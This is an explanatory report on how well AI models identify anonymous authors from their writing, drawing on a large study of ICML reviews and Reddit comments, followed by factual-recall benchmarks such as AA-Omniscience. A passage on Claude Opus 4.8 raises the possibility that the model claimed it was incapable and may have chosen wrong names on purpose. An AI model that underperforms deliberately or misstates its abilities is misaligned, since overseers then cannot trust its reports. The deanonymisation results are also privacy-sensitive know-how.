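One reader of Dynomight's results said they tend to ignore tests that give each model only one try, which seems a little too strict. When Desai and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments, it named the right user every time for 25% of them and never for 63%. For the other 12%, the result varied between runs. Still, the model failed at least once on about a third of the comments it ever got right, so a single success is less reliable than a single failure.

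### The reversal in Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's next version, Claude Opus 4.8, seemed worse at this. The writer of the jiu-jitsu paragraphs tried again with prompts as close as possible to those that had worked. Opus 4.8 refused far more often, and its guesses were all wrong. A second tester, using Piper's prompt on a small set of samples, also found a decline.

A third tester had to persuade Opus 4.8 over four turns before it would guess who wrote a piece on Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. The right name was not among its first twenty guesses. Opus 4.7 named the writer correctly from the same prompt without refusing. But Opus 4.8 had not lost the skill completely, since it had previously identified the same writer from 500 words of a forthcoming post with the most obvious clues removed.

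Many commenters suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to decline, perhaps to protect people's privacy. This fits the refusals well. One tester paraphrased Opus 4.8 as replying that it was incapable of the task and that reports about earlier Claude models were self-deception or manipulation. Another person found some of Claude's failures suspiciously close. In its reasoning about a neutral text, Claude mentioned the right industry just before it gave up. If the commenters are right, Opus 4.8 resembles Cedar, the model in the earlier example that can identify the columnist but declines to. However, training to decline doesn't as easily explain the wrong guesses Opus 4.8 made when it agreed to try.

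Refusals may also depend on the software around a model. When Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on 1,258 Reddit comments, it gave no answer for 323 of them through Claude Code and for 14 through the API. A comparison of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 would have to run both through the same software.

Another suggestion was that Opus 4.8 was a weaker model in general, based on its lower score on VendingBench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. One lower score is weak evidence, and a slight general decline seems unlikely to explain why a skill went from fairly reliable to almost absent.

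A changed data mixture could explain both symptoms. If Anthropic used more machine-written text in pretraining, a smaller share of what the model saw would have come from human authors, and it would have become less sure who wrote what. Post-training that rewards admitting uncertainty would then turn many weak guesses into refusals. No direct evidence supports this explanation. It also requires Opus 4.8 to have come from a different pretrained model than 4.7, though the two were released within a few months of each other.

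It is also possible that Opus 4.7 was the exception. Something in its post-training may have improved the skill by accident, and Anthropic may have left that out when training the next model.

Chance could also explain some of the reported decline. The writer of the jiu-jitsu paragraphs said that even Opus 4.7 had been inconsistent, and that other people who repeated the test on the same writing had very different success rates. If both models had a 50% chance of naming the writer of a text, a given model would still fail five times in a row about 3% of the time. Luck alone is unlikely to explain three separate reports of a decline, although people who saw no change had little reason to post.

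Refusals probably rose and accuracy likely fell somewhat, but the reports don't show why. A forced-choice test like the one that revealed Cedar's knowledge would narrow down the cause. If Opus 4.8 did no better than guessing, training it to decline would be a poor explanation, unless the model was also choosing wrong names on purpose.

Desai and colleagues included neither version in their main authorship tests, so their large samples can't be used to compare the two. But their results for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 show that later Claude models could identify many authors. Someone who tested only Opus 4.8 would have underestimated both its predecessor and its successors.

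## Author identification tested on thousands of texts

Writers who test models on their own drafts have only a few texts each. Desai and colleagues collected 18,677 texts by more than 5,000 people and gave them to the same set of models. Their study is the best measurement so far of how much models differ at author identification, and it includes several clues about why.

### One text and one prompt

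In each request, the researchers gave the model one text and used a fixed prompt to ask for its best answer about who wrote it, even if unsure, along with supporting quotations and a confidence level. The models had no web access, tools, writing samples or list of candidates. The researchers had removed bylines, biographies, links and similar giveaways from the texts but left in references to the writer's own published work.

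The largest set consists of 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The reviews were anonymous, and the conference never revealed who wrote them. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study, had been a programme co-chair and still had the record of who wrote each one. Daumé ran this part alone and did not show the reviews to any co-author. Six researchers, four of them co-authors of the study, contributed another 398 of their own private reviews.

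The other four sets are public writing from after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They contain 1,559 signed reviews from 47 journals, 120 papers on language technology, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words.

A model can name the author of a well-known passage if it has seen the two together in training. That cannot happen with the ICML reviews, because no public page connects a review to its reviewer. The model must have learned something about the reviewer from other writing, such as papers or blog posts, and then recognised it in a text it had never seen. The dates of the public texts rule out memorisation for Opus 5.5, but not for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released about ten days after the researchers finished collecting. Fable 5.2's knowledge ends in June 2026, but its post-training could have included later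 text. Since it did just as well on the private reviews, leaked texts probably contributed little.

The ICML set also addresses a weakness of Kelsey Piper's test, where models may have named Piper only because she was a likely guess. The average ICML reviewer wrote fewer than five of the 15,136 reviews, so a model that kept guessing the same reviewer would nearly always be wrong.

### The results

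The main comparison covers Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An appendix adds results for Google's later Gemini 4 Carbon on all the texts except the ICML reviews. The table shows how often each model named the right person, as a percentage of the texts for which it gave an answer. Except in the ICML set, the table leaves out texts that Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled as written by AI.

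| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Carbon | Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | not run | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Private reviews | 396 | 56.3 | 41.4 | 40.5 | 40.9 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Signed public reviews | 789 | 39.3 | 28.4 | 34.5 | 30.7 | 24.1 | 9.9 |
| Papers (any co-author) | 90 | 57.3 | 43.2 | 40.4 | 40.0 | 28.9 | 10.1 |
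| Stories | 191 | 34.6 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 20.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 |
| Reddit comments | 1,230 | 31.8 | 17.2 | 12.3 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The ICML set has so many reviews that sampling error is about one percentage point at most, so Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol on that set is real. The lead is 1.2 logits, which means Opus 5.5's odds of a right answer are more than three times as high. The scoring accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Under exact matching, Fable 5.2's score drops from 55.5% to 50.2%.

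The models also differ in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 stated at least 25% confidence in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. At the same threshold, 76% of Opus 5.5's answers and 52% of GPT-6.1 Sol's were correct. DeepSeek's model stated an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time. Someone trying to unmask authors could discard Fable 5.2's low-confidence answers and rely on the rest, but could not use DeepSeek's stated confidence this way.

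### A skill on which the same models tie

Desai and colleagues also tested whether models can tell AI writing from human writing. Each model judged 860 documents, deciding separately whether a person or an AI had written the prose and which had come up with the ideas. On prose, Fable 5.2 was right 94.4% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 93.4%, Opus 5.5 and Argon 93.3% each, and DeepSeek's model 71.1%.

The tie could be an artefact, since all three models lost most of their points on human text that an AI had rewritten or polished. Some of those edits changed only about 2% of the words and may be close to undetectable. A larger run on 36,427 documents gives a fairer comparison by setting each model's threshold so that it wrongly flags 1% of human texts. At those thresholds, Opus 5.5 catches 96.1% of AI prose and GPT-6.1 Sol catches 95.3%, a gap of only 0.2 logits.

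Across 61 models with an ECI score, accuracy at identifying authors had a correlation of 0.94 with general capability. This is a stricter measure of accuracy, which requires the model to identify the source of both the prose and the ideas. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 84% on it, Opus 5.5 scored 81%, and Argon scored 74%. Argon's lower score comes mostly from 50 stories that people wrote from a model's ideas.

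Detecting AI text largely follows general capability, while author identification separates models that detect AI text about equally well. But the 61 models span more than two years of progress, and a correlation over such a wide range is weak evidence about close rivals. The study gives no ECI scores for individual models, so the similar ECI capability of Opus 5.5, Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol in November 2026 is only inferred from their detection results. Fable 5.2 is also the best of the five models at both skills, and DeepSeek's model is the worst at both. Author identification probably depends on general capability too, but individual models deviate from the trend far more than they do in detection.

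A third task separates the models even more. The researchers had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked which company's model had written each one. On texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Opus 5.5 named the right company 97.8% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 58.8%. With all the tasks side by side, the gap between these two models looks like this:

| Task | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Opus 5.5's lead in logits |
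|---|---|---|---|
| Telling AI prose from human prose | 93.3% | 93.4% | −0.02 |
| Naming the company behind an AI text | 97.8% | 58.8% | 3.44 |
| Private reviews | 41.4% | 9.3% | 1.93 |
| Reddit comments | 17.2% | 5.4% | 1.29 |
| ICML 2020 reviews | 48.8% | 22.3% | 1.20 |
| Papers | 43.2% | 28.9% | 0.63 |
| Signed public reviews | 28.4% | 24.1% | 0.22 |
| Stories | 21.5% | 24.6% | −0.18 |

The size of the gap in author identification evidently depends on whose texts the testers use. Some of the variation is chance, since the private reviews come from only six people and GPT-6.1 Sol's lead on stories amounts to about six stories. But the gap differs far too much between the ICML reviews and the signed public reviews for chance to explain it. One possible but untested reason is that both developers may have collected earlier signed reviews that journals had published by the same people, while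 a model could learn about an ICML reviewer only from other kinds of writing.

The earlier calculation assumed that each model's residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Under that assumption, a gap of 1.2 logits or more on a skill chosen in advance would appear in about one comparison in eleven, so the ICML result is large but not extraordinary. The gap in naming companies would be nearly impossible under the same assumption. It seems to come from GPT-6.1 Sol's tendency to answer OpenAI or Anthropic, which it did for 93% of the texts in that task. As a result, it recognised only 32% of the texts by Google's models.

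### Which writers the models recognise

The more a person has published, the more likely each model is to name them. For stories, the researchers counted the ratings that a writer's books had received on Goodreads, a site for readers. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 4% of the stories by people with no Goodreads profile, 50% of those by people with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 34 by people with more. Opus 5.5, Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol each identified the writer of at least 29 of those 34 stories, but of none of the stories by people without a profile, so the models differ mainly in how often they identify writers between these two groups.

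On Reddit, the measure was how much a user had posted in the same community (a subreddit) between June 2025 and May 2026:

| Posts and comments in the subreddit | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 1–50 | 12.8% | 7.2% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| 51–200 | 33.1% | 18.4% | 10.2% | 4.7% |
| 201–500 | 53.6% | 29.0% | 18.8% | 9.0% |
| Over 500 | 68.9% | 36.0% | 19.4% | 13.3% |

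Every model does better on more active users, but Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is between 1.3 and 1.5 logits in all four bands of users who had posted at all. User activity therefore explains almost none of the lead, and whatever causes it must affect occasional and prolific users about equally. The cause could be that Anthropic gave Reddit more weight in its data mixture, that it kept usernames attached to comments when cleaning the data, or that Opus 5.5 has more parameters.

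Authors are much easier to identify in some communities than in others. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 79% of the comments from r/cpp, a forum about the programming language C++, and 50% from r/ProgrammingLanguages, but only 13% from r/AskAnthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that developers may sample programming forums more heavily to improve their models' coding. If so, the skill at identifying C++ programmers would be a side effect of training for coding. Alternatively, a few prolific users may write most of the long comments on a small forum, so guessing their names would often be right. The 32 subreddits average only 39 comments each, so the individual percentages are rough.

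To estimate the model's exposure to each ICML reviewer more directly, the researchers counted how often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in Dolma, an open collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the share of a reviewer's reviews that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly. The correlation was weaker for the number of papers a reviewer had published (0.13) and for citations (0.11).

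A correlation of 0.31 is modest, but the true link between exposure and recognition is probably stronger. Dolma is only a stand-in for Anthropic's training data, and each person's success rate is noisy because it rests on four or five reviews. Counting names also misses unsigned or pseudonymous writing, and it treats a name in a list of committee members the same as a byline.

When asked which AI model wrote a text, Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 also did poorly on the 2026 models, with one correct answer on 1,792 texts. We would expect newer models to be harder to name if exposure matters, because text by and about a new model takes time to accumulate.

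### Asking a model whom it knows

Outsiders can't search the training data of frontier models, so Desai and colleagues used familiarity ratings instead. They prompted each model to rate its familiarity with a name or username from 0 to 3, did this twice in separate requests, and averaged the results. The prompt included only the name, so the text the model later had to attribute could not affect its rating.

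The ratings predict well which authors a model will identify. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. When a Reddit account that Opus 5.5 identified is paired with one it did not, the identified account has the higher rating 89% of the time (counting ties as half) and is the more active one 78% of the time. Even among equally active accounts, Opus 5.5 identified 17–56% of those it called familiar and at most 14% of the others.

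It is less clear what the ratings measure. A high rating shows that the model associates something with the name, and that association is part of being able to produce the name when shown a text. The ratings may therefore be an early measure of the skill more than independent evidence of its cause. Reddit activity and the Dolma counts are weaker predictors, but they come from outside the model.

Opus 5.5 also appears to have seen some usernames without learning much about how those users write. The researchers had it write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the subreddit, and then asked it who had written them. It named the target from at least one imitation for 45% of the users it had both called familiar and identified from real comments, compared with 4% of the 219 users it had called familiar but failed to identify.

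One model's ratings also predict another model's success. Opus 5.5 identified 35% of the public reviews by people whom Argon rated at least 1.5, and 4.5% of the rest. Using Opus 5.5's own ratings, the figures are 29% and 2.5%. The ratings therefore reflect something common to both models, presumably how visible a person is online. This supports the explanation that some people are easier to identify because of greater exposure, but it makes the ratings less useful for explaining why two models differ.

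Differences between the ratings might help with that, if models used the scale in the same way. Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5 to the writers of 397 of the 1,237 Reddit comments it answered, while Argon did so for only 85 of 1,258. For stories, the two models rated almost exactly the same number of writers as familiar. This pattern matches their scores, which are much higher for Opus 5.5 on Reddit and about level on stories. It suggests that Opus 5.5 was exposed to more of Reddit. But more than half of Argon's correct answers on Reddit were for users it had rated below 1.5. Argon can identify more users than its ratings indicate, so the gap in ratings exaggerates any difference in exposure.

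All of this evidence is correlational. People who post a lot may also write more distinctively, return to the same subjects or mention more about themselves, any of which could make them easier to identify. The case for exposure rests on agreement among several imperfect measures.

### What gives a writer away

Opus 5.5 named an author for 12% of research papers when given five keywords, 53% when given only the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. The title and abstract therefore contain most of the information it needs, although this test covered only 34 papers.

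Reviews are different because many people could usually review a given paper, so its subject alone does not single one out. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer for 2% of the public reviews when given only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and for 28% when given the review itself.

References to the reviewer's own work are a much stronger clue. Only 106 of the 1,559 public reviews contain one, but Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of those, compared with 17% of the rest. A model still has to link the work to its author, and the models differ less on these reviews than elsewhere. Opus 5.5 and Argon identified 76% of the reviewers, and GPT-6.1 Sol identified 60%.

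To test how much identification depends on wording, the researchers had Argon rewrite texts to make the style harder to recognise while keeping the content the same. On private reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15% for both Opus 5.5 and Argon. On papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. Style seems to matter most where the content gives few clues about the writer. But rewriting also blurs small details of content, so not all of the drop on reviews is due to style.

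Author identification therefore depends partly on knowing research fields and partly on recognizing style, and how much each matters varies with the text. Two models could score the same on papers and very differently on reviews. Carbon and GPT-6.1 Sol come close to this, with Carbon ahead by 0.5 logits on papers and 1.9 on private reviews.

### Names on a list

Someone trying to identify an ICML reviewer could narrow the search with the conference's published list of reviewers. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the list along with each of 2,000 reviews, and its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%, and Fable 5.2 picked the right person about nine times in ten when the name was listed. For many of the reviews it had failed before, it must have known enough to recognize the right name but not to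 recall it unaided. In those cases it resembled Birch, the invented model that had learned the columnist's writing but named someone else.

A list of candidate authors helps only if the model has information about the names on it. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) replaced the names with anonymous labels and supplied no writing samples. An open model from Alibaba's Qwen family chose the correct label out of 15 in 7.3% of cases, compared with 6.7% expected from random guessing.

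Short lists of real names make the task easy enough for much older models to beat chance. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, showed two open models the title and abstract of a paper newer than their training data, with five possible authors from the same field. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the correct author first 42% of the time and Llama 3 70B 40%, a difference that could easily be luck. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11% on a smaller set, which is a poor benchmark for human ability because guessing would give 20%.

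Prominence hardly mattered in that study. The true author stayed on the model's shortlist in 54% of cases when they were the co-author with the most publications, and in 52% when they were the one with the fewest. Exposure may matter most when a model must come up with the author's name itself. A model that is given five names only needs to judge who fits the subject, which could explain the apparent conflict with the evidence on exposure.

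Search can make up for missing knowledge in a similar way. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) gave an agent with web access a summary of everything a user had posted on Hacker News, a technology forum, with names and links removed. The agent identified 226 of 338 users, and 90% of its identifications were correct. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden. A related test matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. The share of users correctly matched fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, at the same 90% precision. Results like these measure how well a system searches and compares.

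### Is the comparison between models fair?

Desai and colleagues ran every model at its developer's default reasoning effort, which was high for Fable 5.2 and DeepSeek's model and medium for the others. To see how much effort matters, they tested 442 Reddit comments at several effort settings and grouped the accounts by each model's own familiarity ratings.

Effort made the most difference for accounts that a model knew slightly. On 19 such accounts, Fable 5.2's score rose from 8% at low effort to 44% at maximum, much as thinking helps models recall rare facts. It scored about 90% at every setting on accounts it knew very well. On accounts it did not know, it named nobody until maximum effort, when it scored 8%. Opus 5.5 and Argon also gained most on slightly familiar accounts, by 21 and 12 points.

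The difference in default effort settings probably explains little of Fable 5.2's lead. Going from medium to high effort raised its accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8% on all accounts with some familiarity. Opus 5.5, Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol all ran at medium, though "medium" may mean a different amount of reasoning at each company. But going from the lowest setting to the highest improved Opus 5.5's results by only about 0.7 logits on accounts it knew at all, which is less than Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol on Reddit or on the ICML reviews.

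The software around a model can matter far more than its effort setting. The researchers ran Fable 5.2 on 500 Reddit comments through both the API and Claude Code, where it had often failed to answer. They tested each setup with two prompts, the detailed one from the main study and one that only asked which user wrote the comment.

| | Detailed prompt | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| API | 181 correct | 157 correct |
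| Claude Code | 145 correct | 22 correct |

Fable 5.2's success rate therefore ranged from 4% to 36% on the same comments, a difference of 2.5 logits, which is larger than any gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in author identification. With the simple prompt in Claude Code, Fable 5.2 refused 443 times, mostly because it might accuse the wrong person. A tester who used only that combination would have concluded that the model could barely do the task. Refusals do not explain the gaps in the main results, because those runs went through APIs, where even the models that refused most often, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, refused on under 2% of documents.

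Fable 5.2 is also the newest of the five models in the main comparison, so some of its lead may be ordinary progress. But newer models do not always gain this much. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, by about 0.8 logits. Carbon came out four weeks after Argon and costs several times as much to run, yet it leads Argon by only 0.2 logits on Reddit and is no better on private reviews. If Google trained Carbon and Argon on much the same data, that would explain why they recognise much the same people, but Google has not said whether it did.

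Model size is harder to rule out. In the detection test, GPT-6.1 Sol cost the researchers about \$13 per 1,000 documents, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost \$74, so Sol may well be a much smaller model with less capacity to store rare names. Astra was not included in the authorship tests. But price is an unreliable guide to size, and Argon cost even less than Sol yet named many more ICML reviewers.

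The two tests that could best explain GPT-6.1 Sol's low scores did not include it. The researchers gave the list of reviewers only to Fable 5.2 and varied reasoning effort only for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon. If Sol matched Opus 5.5 when given a list of names, it would be like Birch, with the knowledge in its weights but unable to retrieve it. If it stayed far behind, it would more likely be like Alder, which never learned enough about these people.

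## Recall of obscure facts compared across models

Naming the author of a text requires both knowledge of the person and the ability to recognise them in the writing. Factual questions don't require this recognition because they specify the information needed, usually a single name, date or number. Large sets of such questions therefore measure parametric knowledge more directly than the authorship tests do. However, some models decline to answer far more often than others, which complicates comparisons.

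### How AA-Omniscience works

The test with the most published results for current models is AA-Omniscience, run by Artificial Analysis. Its original 6,000 questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), cover 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. A program running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, then revised or dropped any that were ambiguous or too dependent on one source's wording.

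One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct, 28.0 counts as incorrect, and a reply saying the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Models answer without search tools or documents, and the prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. Another model grades the answers.

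Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The three measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong answer therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%.

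The index runs from −100 to 100 and builds on a proposal from SimpleQA, an earlier OpenAI test of short factual questions, to give one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstention and a penalty λ for a wrong answer. Answering then raises a model's expected score if its chance q of being right is greater than λ/(1 + λ). AA-Omniscience sets λ to 1, so answering helps only when the model is more likely right than wrong. Ordinary accuracy is equivalent to setting λ to 0, so a guess never lowers the score.

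A model can rank well on the index without much knowledge. One that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original results, though no real model came close to declining every question.

### Equal knowledge, unequal guessing

In the original results, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 both had an accuracy of 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Of the 61 questions in every 100 that each model did not get fully right, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 49 and Grok 4 to 39. That puts GPT-5's index at about −10 and Grok 4's at about 0.

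The same thing happened with later models. Figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and those for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. The counts of wrong and unanswered questions follow from the formulas:

| Model | Right, per 100 | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
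| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 41 | 5 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 |

Google's two models had almost the same accuracy, but the newer one gave about half as many wrong answers. Google may have changed how readily the model answers without much changing how many facts it can recall.

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April 2026 but came third on the index. The order depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks above GPT-5.5 only when λ is greater than about 0.13. Someone who checks every answer might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5.

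A model can raise its accuracy by guessing more often, without knowing more. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 got 18 more right and 18 more wrong, which left the index unchanged. Fable 5.1 may have known nothing that Fable 5 didn't, and gained the 18 right answers by guessing on about 36 questions that Fable 5 would have left unanswered.

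### Recall and overall rank today

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and renames the index "net score". According to the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore answers about 12 questions in 100 incorrectly and leaves about 9 unanswered or partly answered.

Fable 5.2 also ranks first on the company's Intelligence Index. GPT-6.2 Astra comes second on both the overall index and recall accuracy, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported on 17 November. At the very top, then, accuracy and general capability agree. Hallucination rates follow a different pattern:

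| Model | Overall score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | highest | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% |

Fable 5.2's rate is calculated from its other two results, Carbon's rate is for medium reasoning effort, and Argon's overall score dates from 27 October. None of this changes the broad pattern that Google's models abstain when they would probably be wrong, while the others often guess.

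The comparison with overall rank is partly circular because AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. Lowering a model's hallucination rate from 59% to 4% adds 2.75 points to its overall score, more than GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Carbon. Two models could therefore tie on the index because one recalls more facts and the other hallucinates less.

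Argon's caution makes it hard to judge how much it knows. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest net score, 48, so Argon scored no higher. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, Argon answered at most about 50% of the questions correctly. At that limit, it would have answered about 2% incorrectly and left about 48% unanswered or partly answered.

To match Fable 5.2's 79 right answers, Argon would have needed to get 29 (60%) of the 48 questions it declined right. That seems too high for questions a model chose not to answer. But about 96% of the answers it gave were right, which suggests that it declined even when its best guess was more likely right than wrong. So the 29-point gap probably overstates the difference in knowledge, and only a test that required an answer could show by how much.

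In the authorship study, where the prompt did ask for a best guess, Argon hardly ever refused, so its caution evidently depends a lot on the prompt. It also named far more of the conference reviewers than GPT-6.1 Sol did. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon scored 53 and Sol 52 on the Intelligence Index at the end of September. They were therefore similarly capable by that measure at the time, although Artificial Analysis ran Sol at a higher effort setting than the authorship study did. Four weeks later, Argon scored 50 and Sol 55 on version 5 of the index.

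### Models that tie on reasoning and differ on recall

Google's FACTS suite tests models' factual accuracy both with documents supplied and from memory. In 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69%, GPT-5 scored 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62% with documents. From memory, they scored 76%, 56% and 31%. The largest gap between models was about 0.4 logits with documents and nearly 2 logits from memory.

Caution may explain some of Claude's deficit, since Anthropic's models of that period guessed less than their rivals. The size of the deficit also depended on the questions. On AA-Omniscience in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had an accuracy of 36%, only three points below GPT-5. Opus 4.1 was older than the Claude model in the FACTS comparison, so if anything we would expect it to be further behind.

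Anthropic has since moved ahead, at least on AA-Omniscience. In April 2026, the three most accurate models were from OpenAI and Google, at 56% to 57%. Claude Fable 5, released in June, reached 65%, and Fable 5.1 reached 67% on the same version of the test. Weak recall in a developer's model is therefore a poor guide to how well its models will recall facts a year later.

Smaller gaps of the same kind remain. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were nearly tied on the Intelligence Index, at 58 and 57. Both also scored 78% on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the expert-written exam Humanity's Last Exam. But on the knowledge half, Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. Each half has 500 questions, so the eight-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance.

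But 8 points is only 0.3 logits, well within the range of ordinary residuals. GPT-6 Astra also beat Opus 5.5 by 11 points on a set of research-level physics problems. The two models nearly tied on the overall index because their strengths in different areas roughly cancelled out.

The testing setup can complicate comparisons, as in another near-tie. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 an overall score of 61 and Claude Fable 5 a score of 60. On AA-Omniscience, Fable 5 led by 65% to 61%. The two models had similar hallucination rates, so a difference in guessing would not explain the lead.

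However, Anthropic's safeguards pass some of Fable 5's requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this on 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Artificial Analysis included the substitute answers in its scores, while another tester, Vals AI, also published results that counted every refusal as a failure. If every substitute answer had been right, counting them as failures would cut Fable 5's accuracy to about 56% and put it behind Opus 5. The true effect is probably smaller, but it still makes Fable 5's four-point lead uncertain.

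Reasoning effort seems to matter less for recall than for many other tasks, at least at the upper settings. Fable 5.2's recall accuracy rises only from 77% at high effort to 79% at maximum. Opus 5.5's overall score rises from 35 to 58, but over a wider range, from low effort to maximum. The figures don't include recall at low effort, where the difference may be larger.

### Different leaders in different fields

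Jackson and colleagues found that no model led in every domain. Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a less capable model, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

They conclude that people should choose a model based on the field they need it for, which is sensible. But a change of leader between domains is weak evidence of a large difference in knowledge, because the top three models were within five points of each other on the overall index and even small differences between domains could reorder them.

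Luck in the choice of questions could also explain such differences. A domain has 1,000 questions on average, and with accuracy and error rates like those of Opus 4.1, the index for one domain has a standard error of about 2.6 points. In the study, scores barely moved across ten reruns of the whole test for a sample of models, but the reruns used the same questions, so they don't rule out this kind of luck.

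The domain results also use the index, which reflects both how much a model recalls and how readily it guesses. Grok 4 might lead in health because it recalls more medical facts or because it is better at declining to answer when it would be wrong. Publishing accuracy and hallucination rates for each domain would help distinguish these explanations.

### How the choice of questions stretches gaps

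Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on models from several developers and used the results to keep the test difficult. Version 1.1 also removed questions that had become too easy. This makes the test more useful for ranking the best models, but it can make the gaps between them look bigger.

Suppose two models answer 90 and 85 out of 100 questions correctly, including 80 that both get right. If the testers remove those 80, the scores become 10 and 5 out of 20, or 50% and 25%. The gap grows from 0.5 to 1.1 logits although neither model has changed. In practice, the change to version 1.1 lowered net scores by only 2 points on average, partly because Artificial Analysis also added new questions. But the original questions had already been through a similar filter.

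Filtering can also disadvantage particular models. If two models each know a different half of a question pool and the testers discard every question that one of them knows, that model will score 0% and the other 100%. Filtering with models from several developers greatly reduces this bias, but a new model that learned from much the same data as one of the filtering models could still inherit some of the disadvantage.

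Most of the sources are in English, and many come from the United States and Britain, so the test is of little use for judging a model trained mainly on Chinese or Arabic texts. Jackson and colleagues also warn that questions written by GPT-5 may favor OpenAI's models, though GPT-5's index of about −10 suggests that any advantage was modest.

### Accuracy follows size, guessing does not

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tend to have higher accuracy among open-weight models, whose sizes are public. They found no consistent relationship between size and hallucination rate. For example, Llama 3.1 405B did better on the index than versions of Kimi K2, a larger model, because it guessed less.

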